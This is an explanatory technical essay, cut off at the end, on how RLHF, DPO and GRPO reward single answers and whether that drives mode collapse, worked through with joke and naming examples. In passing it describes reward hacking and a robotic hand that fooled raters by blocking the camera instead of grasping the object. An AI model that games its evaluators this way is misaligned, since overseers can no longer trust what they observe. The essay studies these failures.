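# Can Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Reward Varied Answers?

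## How RLHF scores answers, and the claim that it ignores variety

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model, after its initial training on text, so that people rate its answers more highly. Raters compare answers, a second neural network learns to predict their judgements, and the developer then trains the language model to produce answers that this network scores highly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat among the models trained this way.

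Suppose a million people ask such a model for a knock-knock joke. The model can produce dozens of decent ones, and one has a slightly higher learned score than the others. Telling that joke every time earns the highest available score in every conversation. Each user gets a good joke and has no reason to complain. Only someone who compared the conversations would notice the repetition, and the score has no term for repetition across conversations.

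Some critics trace the sameness of chatbot writing to this feature of RLHF. Part of the claim can be checked with algebra, but algebra can't show how much of the sameness in real models comes from this feature. Judging the claim requires knowing exactly what receives a score.

### From comparisons to a score

A language model gives every possible answer y to a prompt x some probability. In reinforcement learning, this distribution, π(y|x), is called the policy. Casper and colleagues divide RLHF into three steps: collecting feedback on answers from the current model, fitting a reward model to that feedback, and optimising the policy.

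*Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's online book on RLHF, describes how the feedback is usually collected. A rater converses with the model, receives two possible answers to the latest message, and marks which is better on a scale. The scale may have five points with a tie in the middle, or eight points with no tie, as in Anthropic's early work. Developers commonly reduce the mark to a binary signal, which records only which answer won, before training on it. The winner need not be a good answer, only better than the other, and the two can be so close in content that the choice is mostly noise.

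The reward model is a network that takes one prompt and one answer and returns a number, r(x, y). Developers usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from the 1950s for ranking things from paired comparisons. It makes the probability that raters prefer y₁ to y₂ depend on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

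where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores mean an even split among raters, and a gap of 1 means that about 73 per cent of them prefer the higher-scoring answer. If y⁺ is the answer that won a comparison and y⁻ the one that lost, training adjusts the network to make −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) as small as possible on average over the data. The binary signal discards how strongly any one rater felt, but the formula recovers some of that from how often raters agree.

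Suppose joke A is "best by a hair", with a true score of 2.01 against 2.00 for joke B. Raters would then choose A in 50.25 per cent of comparisons. Telling that rate apart from an even split, at two standard errors, would take about 160,000 comparisons of these two jokes. Developers collect far fewer for any one pair, so a reward model's ordering of nearly equal answers is largely due to chance in the data. Developers then train the policy as if that ordering were real.

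The rater compares two answers, but r scores only one at a time. The comparison places each answer on a common scale for its prompt, after which its score no longer depends on the other answer. A score that depends only on the prompt and a single answer is a per-answer reward. RLHF does not strictly require this kind of reward. In the formal framework of Casper and colleagues, people can evaluate a batch of several outputs, so a set-level reward, in which one answer's credit depends on the others, would still count as RLHF. Standard chatbot training uses a per-answer reward.

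### Training the policy against the score

The last step changes the policy so that its answers score well on average. Most versions also include a KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before RLHF. With π₀ for the reference model, the quantity to maximise, averaged over prompts, is

J(π) = Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) − β Σ π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

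where both sums run over all possible answers y and β sets the weight of the penalty. Without some such restraint, the policy tends to drift towards odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. Raising the measured reward in this way without achieving what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

The first sum is a weighted average. Take ten jokes, one with a score of 2.01 and nine with a score of 2.00. A policy that always tells the top joke averages 2.01, and a policy that tells all ten equally often averages 2.001. Variety therefore lowers the average score by 0.009 per user. Multiplying the number of users by a million multiplies both totals by a million, so the policy that tells only the top joke still scores higher. The top joke's score is the same on the millionth telling as on the first, so repetition never makes another joke the better choice.

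The second sum does depend on the whole distribution, so the claim needs more qualification than its short statements suggest. If the reference model told all ten jokes equally often, a policy that settled on one of them would incur a penalty of 2.3β (β times the natural logarithm of 10). For any β above about 0.004, this penalty is larger than the 0.009 the policy would gain, so a tiny advantage need not lead to total repetition. The formal analysis in the next section calculates the balance between gain and penalty. But the penalty favors resemblance to the reference model, so it encourages variety only to the extent that the reference model had it. If the reference model already told one joke nine times in ten, the penalty would push the policy to keep doing so.

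Developers also don't necessarily set β with variety in mind. In the discussion of mode collapse described below, one reader pointed out that OpenAI had chosen the KL budget of WebGPT, a question-answering system, by asking people how factual individual answers were. For tasks such as story ideas, the same reader suggested showing evaluators three samples from each candidate model. Evaluators could then mark a model down for giving the same idea three times, which they can't do when they see only one sample.

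### DPO and GRPO

Two later methods have changed how the training runs, and both keep the per-answer form.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which researchers at Stanford published in 2023, removes the separate reward model. It starts from the same Bradley-Terry formula and the same KL-penalised objective, but replaces the reward with β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]. Training then raises this quantity for the winning answer in each comparison relative to the losing one. Each comparison still consists of one prompt, two answers and a verdict, with no record of how often the policy gives the winning answer to other people.

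Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, looks at first as though it might be different. For each prompt it samples a group of answers, scores each one, and computes an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. The group supplies a baseline, so training does not need another network to estimate the expected reward. Each reward rᵢ is still computed from one answer alone.

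The grouping in GRPO does little for variety. Suppose a group of four answers contains joke A three times, with a reward of 2.01 each, and joke B once, with a reward of 2.00. The mean is 2.0075 and the standard deviation is about 0.0043, so each copy of joke A receives an advantage of about +0.58 and joke B receives about −1.73. Training therefore pushes down the only different answer. The advantages would be the same if the gap between the jokes were 1 instead of 0.01, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. If all four answers were joke A, every advantage would be zero, so the repetition would not be penalized. A developer who wants GRPO to favour variety has to change what goes into rᵢ.

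### Two statements of the claim

Two comments on *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a large AI safety readership, concisely state the claim that RLHF ignores variety. The pseudonymous researcher janus published the post in November 2022 while working at Conjecture, an AI safety company. It compared two OpenAI models: davinci, which had only learned to predict text, and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. The tuned model concentrated its probability on a few outputs although many others would have been suitable. janus called this "mode collapse", a term borrowed from work on image generators.

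When janus asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 repeatedly gave nearly the same noncommittal reply, often with more than 99 per cent of the probability on a single next word. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight excess at 42, while text-davinci-002 heavily favoured 97. Other wordings changed the favourite, but it usually had between 10 and 70 per cent of the probability. Raising the temperature, a sampling setting that flattens the probabilities, did not restore the variety. At 1.4 little changed, and at 1.9 the text became nonsense before the stock reply became less dominant. The bugs result was less extreme than it looked, since a reader who reran the bare question found that only about 36 per cent of the probability led to the evasive template.

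The knock-knock joke illustrates an explanation from Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, who wrote that RLHF has no diversity bonus and judges each datapoint in isolation. If a rating covers the full transcript of a conversation, the rater might penalise the model for telling the same joke twice. But Gwern wrote that the standard setup offers no way to learn a randomised strategy or to maximise novelty.

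The other comment came from Paul Christiano, whose 2017 paper with colleagues popularised the form of RLHF now in use. He argued that RLHF represents what raters want as a function of the prompt and the completion, and that such a function cannot depend on the distribution of the model's outputs. Human preferences do depend on that distribution, he said, because the model operates in a world that contains other copies of itself. His example was best-of-N sampling, where a user draws N answers and keeps the best. If all N are the same, the user gains nothing by drawing more than one.

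Christiano thought training would still arrive at a sensible randomised policy in the limit, but that it might take orders of magnitude more labels. He did not explain why in the comment, but the arithmetic above suggests a plausible reason. If every integer from 0 to 100 deserves the same score, any favourite comes from errors in the reward model. With enough comparisons, those errors shrink until the KL penalty can keep the policy near the spread of the reference model. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of comparisons, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times the data. On this reading, more labels would remove a spurious favourite, but they would not help where one joke really is slightly better, or where people want more variety than the reference model had. Christiano thought OpenAI should be interested in a fix, how much depending on how often customers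 cared, and he expected the difficulty to be more technical than conceptual.

He also defended much of the behaviour that janus had found strange. If a user asks whether something is true and the model's probability is 80 per cent, the answer should be "Probably" every time, not "Yes" to four users in five and "No" to the fifth. Variety in answers to factual questions is mostly error. The claim therefore matters only for requests with many acceptable answers, or for uses that draw on several answers at once, such as best-of-N, majority voting over several attempts at a problem, or simulating a varied population of survey respondents. A sceptic could go further and say that if one joke is the best, a model that always tells it is working as intended, and anyone who values variety should write it into the objective. The sceptic would still be conceding the factual part of the claim, that the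 usual objective does not include variety.

### The correction about text-davinci-002

The post was originally titled "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". janus later changed the title and added a correction at the top, which said that according to several credible sources, OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned it by supervised learning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7, the highest mark. janus had discussed the model's behaviour with dozens of people for months, and none of them had contradicted the assumption that it was trained with RLHF.

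The bug and random-number examples are therefore much weaker evidence about RLHF, though they may still bear on it indirectly. The highly rated outputs came from a mix of models that OpenAI had already trained. If some of those models had been through RLHF, supervised training would have copied any narrowness they had. Each output that earned a 7 was also kept regardless of how closely it resembled the others. Given the correction, though, these examples don't demonstrate what reinforcement learning does to variety.

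The post contains two other cases that do involve optimisation against a learned reward. In one, an OpenAI summarisation model that was trained too hard against its reward model wrote every summary to the same template, with recurring misspellings such as "postponees". In the other, an anecdote janus heard from Christiano, OpenAI over-trained a model on a reward for positive sentiment, and whatever story it began, it ended up describing a wedding party. Both models were over-trained, and the second was not rewarded for matching human preferences, so neither case is much evidence about a carefully tuned chatbot.

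*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a reply from March 2023, disputed the original attribution of mode collapse to RLHF. It measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability evenly and low when it concentrates it. The reply reported more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in the RLHF models it examined, and some cases where RLHF models had higher entropy than base models. Although it described its experiments as early, they are enough to show that the reward formula alone does not predict how narrow a given model will be.

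### Within a conversation, between users, and between prompts

Gwern's remark about the full transcript points to a distinction that discussions of "diversity" often blur. Repetition can occur in three places, and a per-answer reward treats each differently.

Ordinary RLHF can teach a model not to repeat itself to a user within a single conversation, because the reward can depend on what the model has already said. Lambert notes that developers commonly treat all earlier turns as part of one long prompt. If a user has already heard joke A and asks for another, the prompt x contains joke A, and the reward r(x, y) can be lower if the model tells it again. The reward can also be lower for repeated jokes when a user asks for ten in one reply, since all ten are part of the answer y.

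Same-prompt diversity is variety among the answers that many users get when they ask the same thing. The reward model receives each conversation as a separate input, without the others. This applies to both the million knock-knock jokes and best-of-N.

Cross-prompt diversity concerns answers to different prompts. A model could write eight different stories about a lighthouse, with eight differently named heroines, then reuse those names in its stories about a divorce, a heist and a voyage to Mars. It would have good same-prompt diversity but poor cross-prompt diversity. The reverse can also happen, and text-davinci-002 came close to it by giving each prompt a stock reply that differed between dissimilar prompts. The wedding parties were a failure of cross-prompt diversity, as is the tendency Gwern describes in *Generative AI mode collapse* for models to move towards rhyme even when the user's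 text does not rhyme.

A method that samples eight answers to one prompt and rewards them for differing can reduce same-prompt repetition, but it has no information about the names in last week's stories unless somebody supplies it. Cross-prompt repetition is also harder to notice. Gwern argues that mode collapse persists partly because post-training makes the typical answer look better immediately, while the loss of diversity shows only across a whole corpus, not in casual use.

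A rater who compares two answers is in much the same position as a casual user. Casper and colleagues call the general problem partial observability. They argue that when people cannot see everything that makes an output good or bad, no function of what they do see can express how desirable it is. Their example is a robotic hand that learned to move between the camera and an object instead of grasping it, because raters watching a flat image could not tell the difference. Similarly, a rater cannot tell whether a joke is stale without seeing what the model has told everyone else.

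In theory, it is still unclear how much variety survives when each answer has a fixed score and a KL penalty applies, what form of reward would make a varied policy the best one, and when choosing at random is better than any single choice. Measurements of trained models are needed to show how much variety disappears and at which stage, since text-davinci-002 narrowed without RLHF. It is also uncertain whether raters and reward models could recognise variety if developers asked them to. In practice, developers would need to test whether rewarding difference produces good answers that differ in substance, and whether the gain carries over to other prompts.

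## Formal analysis: what a fixed score per answer makes optimal

For a single prompt, a policy's expected reward is Σ π(y|x) r(x, y). Training changes the probabilities while the scores stay fixed, so the sum is linear in the probabilities. Moving one percentage point of probability from joke B to joke A changes the total by 0.01 × (r_A − r_B), however often the policy already tells A. If A has the higher score, every such move raises the total until B has no probability left. There is therefore always an optimal policy that gives the same answer every time.

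Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, state this as a proposition and call it almost trivial. In their example, 51 per cent of raters prefer one answer and 49 per cent prefer another. Even if the reward model captures that split exactly, maximising expected reward means giving everyone the first answer. The proof assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over answers and that training finds the best one. Real networks satisfy neither condition exactly, so training tends towards this result, but a given run may stop before reaching it.

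If five jokes tie exactly for the top score, however, every mixture of the five is optimal, from telling one joke every time to telling all five equally often. Expected reward then favors neither a narrow policy nor a varied one. The mixture a model learns depends on where it started and how training changes it.

### How training moves between answers

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study that movement in an idealised case. The policy chooses directly among a few outcomes, and training follows the exact gradient of expected reward in infinitely small steps. Each outcome i has an adjustable number zᵢ, and its probability pᵢ is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of all the exponentials. Its advantage aᵢ is its reward minus the policy's current average reward. The gradient with respect to zᵢ works out as pᵢaᵢ, and so

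d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

The factor pᵢ means that a common answer moves faster than a rare one with the same advantage. Suppose three jokes score 1.0, 0.9 and 0, and the policy produces them 5, 60 and 35 per cent of the time. The average reward is 0.59, so the two good jokes have advantages of 0.41 and 0.31. Multiplied by their probabilities, these become about 0.02 and 0.19, so the second-best joke at first extends its lead over the best one. As the bad joke becomes rarer, the average approaches 0.9 and the second-best joke's advantage vanishes, while the best joke still has an advantage of about 0.1 and eventually overtakes it.

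The abstract's claims are stronger than the theorem supports. According to the abstract, the log-ratio changes linearly with the difference in reward, and collapse is inevitable whatever the exploration strategy or entropy regularisation. But the rate in the theorem depends on the probabilities as well as the rewards. If all the outcomes have equal rewards, every advantage is zero and the probabilities do not change under the exact flow. Sinha and colleagues write that collapse does not require unequal rewards, which is right when some worse answer still has a chance of being chosen. With two jokes scoring 1 at 50 and 30 per cent, and a third scoring 0 at 20 per cent, both good jokes have an advantage of 0.2 and the log of their ratio grows at a rate of 0.04. That rate shrinks as the bad joke becomes less likely. The theorem also covers expected reward alone. Adding a KL penalty or an entropy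 bonus of fixed weight changes the objective and its optimum.

Real training estimates the gradient from random samples, which can make the probabilities of equally rewarded answers diverge even where the exact gradient would leave them unchanged. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) considers K equally good options with a reward of 1 and one bad option with a reward of 0. It analyses a simplified GRPO and REINFORCE, a basic method that raises the probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its reward. Their theorem states that without a KL penalty, and with small enough steps, either method ends up assigning probability 1 to a single good option. An option that happens to be sampled more often early in training becomes more probable, so it is sampled and reinforced more often later.

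The mechanism is more convincing than the proof. The appendix derives an upper bound on the average of exp(−u), where u is the change in the leader's log-odds over a rival in one step, from a lower bound on the average of exp(u), but the lower bound doesn't imply the upper one. With two tied jokes at 50 per cent each and no bad joke left, REINFORCE makes u equally likely to be positive or negative, with the same size either way. The average of exp(−u) is then above 1, but the proof requires it to be below 1. This random walk still spends most of its time near one extreme or the other, because its steps become small there, but the claim of permanent convergence needs a better argument. GRPO also slows this process because a group of tied answers produces no update, so training separates the good options only in groups that also contain a failure.

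### The optimum with a KL penalty

With the KL penalty included, the best policy has a closed form:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why π* is best, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x), and put that into the objective. The terms in π₀ cancel, leaving

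J(π) = β log Z(x) − β Σ π(y|x) log [π(y|x)/π*(y|x)].

The term β log Z(x) does not depend on the policy. The remaining sum is the KL divergence from π to π*, which is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025), a paper on models that answer questions about images, gives a derivation of this kind step by step. DPO has the same optimum.

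Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior. They argue that the penalty makes the problem a sensible one for language models, because maximising reward without it reduces the model to a degenerate distribution.

The optimal mix of answers depends heavily on β. Suppose a model can tell three jokes, and the top joke scores 1.0 while the other two score 0.9. The reference model tells the top joke 20 per cent of the time and each of the others 40 per cent. At β = 0.1, the gap of 0.1 in score multiplies the top joke's weight by e, about 2.72, relative to the others. The weights are then 0.54, 0.4 and 0.4, so the optimal policy tells the top joke about 40 per cent of the time. At β = 0.02, the multiplier is e⁵, about 148, and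 the top joke's share rises to about 97 per cent.

| β | Top joke | Each of the other two | Entropy (at most 1.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 20% | 40% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 21.6% | 39.2% | 1.07 |
| 0.144 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 40.5% | 29.8% | 1.09 |
| 0.02 | 97.4% | 1.3% | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | 99.98% | 0.009% | 0.002 |

At β = 0.1, the optimal policy has an objective value of 0.930, and copying the reference model gives 0.920. Always telling the top joke maximizes expected reward, but its objective value is only 0.839 because the penalty for moving so far from the reference model outweighs the extra reward.

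The table also shows that optimising against a reward can increase variety. The reference model gives each of the other jokes twice the probability of the top joke, so a mild push towards the top joke makes the spread more even. Variety peaks at β = 0.144, where the multiplier is 2 and all the jokes are equally likely. As β falls further, the top joke displaces the others, and it does so very quickly between 0.1 and 0.02.

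### The entropy term inside the penalty

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, split the KL penalty into two parts. One is the policy's entropy, H(π) = −Σ π log π. The other is the cross-entropy, −Σ π log π₀, which is large when the policy gives answers that the reference model considers unlikely. The penalty subtracts the cross-entropy and adds the entropy, each with weight β. Gathering the terms gives

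J(π) = Σ π(y|x) [r(x, y) + β log π₀(y|x)] + β H(π).

The cross-entropy part is now included in the reward as a fixed adjustment to each answer's score, which does not depend on the policy's other answers. Only β H(π) depends on how widely the policy spreads its probability.

Gwern's remark that RLHF has no diversity bonus is therefore true of the reward but not of the usual objective, which includes a KL penalty. With that penalty, the objective gives a small bonus for variety among answers to the same prompt, equal to β per unit of entropy. Three equally likely jokes have an entropy of 1.10, so the bonus for telling all three can offset an average score loss of at most 0.11 at β = 0.1, or 0.011 at β = 0.01.

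Entropy also measures variety in strings of text, not in ideas. A policy that tells one joke in ten equally likely wordings has the same entropy as one that tells ten different jokes with equal probability. If the wordings all score well and are likely under the reference model, the bonus is just as large, even though every user gets the same joke.

The concentration that a given β produces depends on the scale of the rewards, because the formula contains only the ratio r/β. Doubling every score has the same effect on the optimum as halving β. Slocum and colleagues give 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range of β for rewards learned from comparisons. Developers have not always chosen β directly. In the first application of RLHF to language models, described in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, they set a target for the KL divergence instead. A controller changed β by at most 2 per cent per update, raising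 it when the policy was too far from the reference model and lowering it when the policy was too close. In the jokes example, the optimal policy has a KL divergence of 0.11 from the reference model at β = 0.1 and 1.45 at β = 0.02. A developer who set a high target would therefore get the concentrated policy without choosing a small β.

### Each prompt on its own

The objective for a set of prompts is the average of J over the individual prompts. Xiao and colleagues use this to solve the problem for each prompt separately, with a normalising constant Z(x) that depends only on that prompt and the reference model. No term combines answers to different prompts, so neither the reward nor the entropy bonus measures whether the heroine of the lighthouse story shares her name with the heroine of the heist.

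For example, suppose two names, Mara and Elin, score equally in both stories, and the reference model uses each name half the time. One policy always writes Mara in both stories. Another always writes Mara in the lighthouse story and Elin in the heist. Both policies get the same reward and the same penalty, 0.69β on each prompt, so J is the same for both. The optimal policy chooses between the names with equal probability, independently for each story, so the two heroines still share a name half the time.

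Same-prompt entropy therefore produces some variety across prompts, but the objective does not reward that variety. If the reference model named the heroine Mara 70 per cent of the time in each of a thousand different stories, and all the names earned equal reward, the optimal policy would call about 700 of the thousand heroines Mara. An author who noticed this in a collection would start using other names. The optimal policy makes no such correction, because the objective treats each story separately and a 70 per cent chance of Mara is already optimal for each one.

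Actual networks do link prompts, because one set of weights produces all the answers. Training on lighthouse stories can therefore change the names in heist stories. This link comes from the network and the training process. It can spread a favoured name to other prompts as easily as it can make the name less common, and the objective neither rewards nor penalises either effect.

### What happens to a divided opinion

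The exponential in π* has a striking effect when raters disagree. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if a share p of raters prefers answer A to answer B, the difference in their rewards is log [p/(1 − p)]. Putting this into the formula for π* raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β:

π*(A)/π*(B) = [π₀(A)/π₀(B)] × [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β).

Slocum and colleagues work this out for an 80/20 split at β = 0.1, assuming that the reference model gives both answers equal probability. The odds of 4 to 1 become 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, so the policy gives the majority's answer about 99.9999 per cent of the time. At β = 0.01 the odds become 4¹⁰⁰ to 1, and the minority's answer would in practice never appear.

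The policy preserves closer splits better when β is at the upper end of the usual range. With 51 per cent of raters on one side, it gives their answer 60 per cent of the time at β = 0.1 and 98 per cent at β = 0.01. If two synonyms tie, the formula keeps the reference model's proportions at every β. Slocum and colleagues argue that the optimal policy will use one synonym nearly all the time if a person has no strong preference between the two, which is too strong as a general statement. It holds when raters have a slight lean and β is near 0.01, or when an error in the reward model has created a gap that raters never expressed.

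Raters' votes can split because they hold different views or because some of them make mistakes. In the preference data that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37 per cent of the time, and they note that much of this may be random error. If raters agree on the better answer but sometimes misjudge it, raising their odds to a high power works like a majority vote and removes the noise. It also removes a minority's considered view, and a table of wins and losses does not show which of the two is being removed.

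Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which the policy gives minority preferences almost no weight. They attribute it to the reference model, and their explanation applies even when β is not small. At β = 1 the power in the formula is 1, so the policy would match the raters' split if the reference model gave both answers equal probability, but it seldom does. Suppose 80 per cent of raters prefer A, but the reference model gives A only 1 per cent of the probability that the two answers share. The optimal policy then gives A about 4 per cent, so the majority view nearly disappears. A perfect reward model would not prevent this, because the distortion comes from the reference model, π₀.

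Xiao and colleagues tested how lopsided reference models are by sampling two answers to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model's probability for one answer against the other was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suggest that length may be responsible, since the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the words and word fragments that make it up. Adding 50 tokens, each with a probability of one half, makes an answer about 10¹⁵ times less likely. At β = 0.1, an 80/20 preference for the longer answer raises its probability relative to the shorter one by a factor of only about a million.

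These measurements compare two exact texts, but an opinion can be worded in many ways. If all the texts that express an opinion have the same reward, their combined share in π* depends on their combined share in π₀. That share can be large even if each wording of a long answer is very unlikely. The measurements show that the reference model largely determines which of two particular answers is more likely. They don't establish that whole viewpoints vanish, which would require the reference model to give little total probability to the texts that express them.

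### A target that is already narrow

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses these observations to explain mode collapse. J(π) equals a constant minus β times the divergence from π to π*, so training with a KL penalty amounts to matching the target distribution π*. If π* puts nearly all its probability on one answer, a collapsed model is a sign that training has worked. Better exploration or a better optimiser would only bring the model closer to that narrow target.

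The diagnosis uses the ratio between any two answers, from which Z(x) cancels:

π*(y₁|x)/π*(y₂|x) = [π₀(y₁|x)/π₀(y₂|x)] exp([r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]/β).

A fixed difference in reward between two answers multiplies their relative probability by a fixed factor, which grows exponentially as β shrinks. GX-Chen and colleagues use β = 0.001 as an example of a low setting. At that setting, the 0.01 difference in reward between the two jokes in the previous section would make the higher-scoring joke about 22,000 times as likely as the other, given equal reference probabilities. Using an ordinary entropy bonus instead of a KL penalty gives the same exponential relationship.

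The same ratio applies to errors in the reward. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, derives it and points out that if the learned reward ranks two samples in the wrong order, the optimal policy favours the worse one. At β = 0.01, a mistaken gap of 0.1 between two equally good jokes also multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by 22,000. Much of the variety that a low β removes could therefore be lost because of noise in the reward.

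When the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and β drops out. This is the normal case in training on mathematics or code, where an automatic check gives every correct answer the same score. If the reference model solves a problem by one method 99 times as often as by another, and both methods work, the optimal policy keeps the ratio of 99 to 1 at any β. Lowering β removes wrong answers but leaves this ratio unchanged. Dang and colleagues also conclude that if REINFORCE training with a KL penalty converges, the good options keep their initial proportions.

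The paper's title makes a stronger claim than the algebra supports. When answers have equal rewards, the optimum stays as varied among them as the reference model was, and in some settings of the jokes example the optimum is more varied than the reference model. In their abstract, GX-Chen and colleagues claim only that common settings tend to specify targets with a single peak. The formula supports this when β is small compared with the gaps in reward, or when the reference model is already lopsided. They propose changing the rewards so that all the good answers become equally likely in the target.

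Researchers disagree on whether a different penalty would help. The usual penalty averages over the policy's own answers. A forward KL penalty averages over the reference model's answers, so it penalizes the policy for giving low probability to answers the reference model is likely to produce. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that under common settings, both penalties tend to produce policies concentrated on one high-reward region. Xiao and colleagues show that the reference model's bias persists under a wider family of penalties. Li et al. (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, argue that the choice of penalty is key to preserving diversity and has been neglected, and they report gains on mathematics and database queries.

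A calculation with the three jokes suggests that each side is partly right. Under a forward KL penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability of βπ₀(y|x)/(λ − r(x, y)), where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. At β = 0.02 the top joke gets 85 per cent, against 97 per cent under the usual penalty. At β = 0.002 it gets 98 per cent and the others still have 0.8 per cent each, against practically nothing under the usual penalty. The forward penalty still concentrates probability on the top joke as β shrinks, but the other jokes' probabilities fall roughly in proportion to β rather than exponentially. That could matter a good deal to someone who draws a few hundred samples in search of a rare solution.

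### Never zero, but often negligible

One reply is that a KL penalty rules out complete collapse. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) rely on a similar argument in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, where they train one model to insert errors into mathematical reasoning and another to detect them. They add a KL penalty and an entropy bonus to keep either model from settling on a few outputs. With these terms, each model's objective has a single optimum against a fixed opponent, and that optimum gives every possible output some probability.

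Any answer with some probability under the reference model keeps some under π*, because the exponential of a finite number is never zero, but that probability can be arbitrarily small. If a million people asked for one of the three jokes, about 26,000 of them would hear something other than the top joke at β = 0.02, and about 180 would at β = 0.01. At β = 0.001, the chance that even one of them would hear a different one is less than one in 10³⁶.

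A very small probability is also hard to correct through training. A GRPO group of eight or sixteen samples will almost never include an answer that the policy gives once in a million attempts, so it will almost never provide evidence that the answer should be more likely.

The guarantee may not hold when people sample answers from a finished model. Many systems use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely next tokens, up to a chosen threshold of total probability. Dang and colleagues used a default threshold of 0.9 in their experiments. If the three jokes begin with different words and the top one has 97 per cent of the probability, that threshold gives the other two a probability of zero.

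## Formal analysis: rewards that depend on the whole distribution of answers

Suppose a developer wants a model to tell one joke about 73 per cent of the time and another about 27 per cent. Without a KL penalty, no fixed pair of scores makes that mix the only best policy, because expected reward is linear in the probabilities. For the mix to be the only best policy, the reward for a joke has to fall as the policy tells it more often, but r(x, y) does not depend on how often the policy gives an answer.

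A developer can supply the missing information by adding a term that depends on the whole policy:

J(π) = Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) + λF(π),

where F is a measure of variety, such as entropy, and λ sets its weight.

### A reward that changes as the policy changes

Shifting a little probability from one answer to another changes this objective in proportion to the difference between their values of

r̃(x, y) = r(x, y) + λ ∂F/∂π(y|x).

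Training in small steps therefore acts as though r̃ were the reward. If F were a weighted sum of the probabilities, its derivative would be constant and r̃ would be a fixed score, but when F is curved, r̃ changes with the policy.

When F is entropy, its derivative is −log π(y|x) − 1. The −1 is the same for every answer and has no effect, which leaves r̃ = r − λ log π. Take two jokes worth 1.0 and 0.9, with λ = 0.1 and no KL penalty. If the policy tells them equally often, their effective rewards are 1.069 and 0.969, so training raises the better joke. If it tells the better joke 90 per cent of the time, they are 1.011 and 1.130, so training raises the other one. The two are equal when

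log [p/(1 − p)] = (1.0 − 0.9)/0.1 = 1,

which gives the better joke a share p of 73.1 per cent and the other 26.9 per cent. Both effective rewards are then 1.031. The variety costs 0.027 in average reward compared with always telling the better joke.

The developer can't compute r̃ once and then train on it. If r̃ is fixed at its values for the balance point, both jokes get the same score, and every mix is again as good as any other. With the values for an even split, the policy does best by telling only the better joke. The developer therefore has to recalculate the reward as training proceeds, in steps small enough that the policy doesn't swing from one joke to the other.

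Research on objectives of this kind is called convex reinforcement learning, or reinforcement learning with general utilities. In general, F depends on how often a policy visits each state, such as each room of a building that a robot explores. Giving one answer to one prompt is the simplest case. "Convex" refers to the loss −F. When −F is convex, as it is when F is entropy, a mixture of two policies is at least as varied as the two are on average, and training cannot get stuck at a mix that is only locally best.

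Another choice of F is the chance that two users who ask for a joke hear different ones, 1 − Σ π(y|x)². Its derivative gives r̃ = r − 2λπ, and at λ = 0.1 the two jokes settle at 75 and 25 per cent, each with an effective reward of 0.85. A third joke with a reward of 0.8 would never appear, because its effective reward would be below 0.85 even at zero probability. Under the entropy term it would appear about 9 per cent of the time, because −log π grows without limit as a joke becomes rarer.

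The usual KL penalty already makes the effective reward depend on the policy, since it changes the reward from r to r̃ = r + β log π₀ − β log π. Several proposed remedies for lost variety change one of these three terms, and none of them needs new human judgements.

### Separate weights for variety and resemblance

Slocum and colleagues give the entropy and cross-entropy parts of the KL penalty separate weights. Their method, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), maximises

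Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) + αH(π) + β Σ π(y|x) log π₀(y|x),

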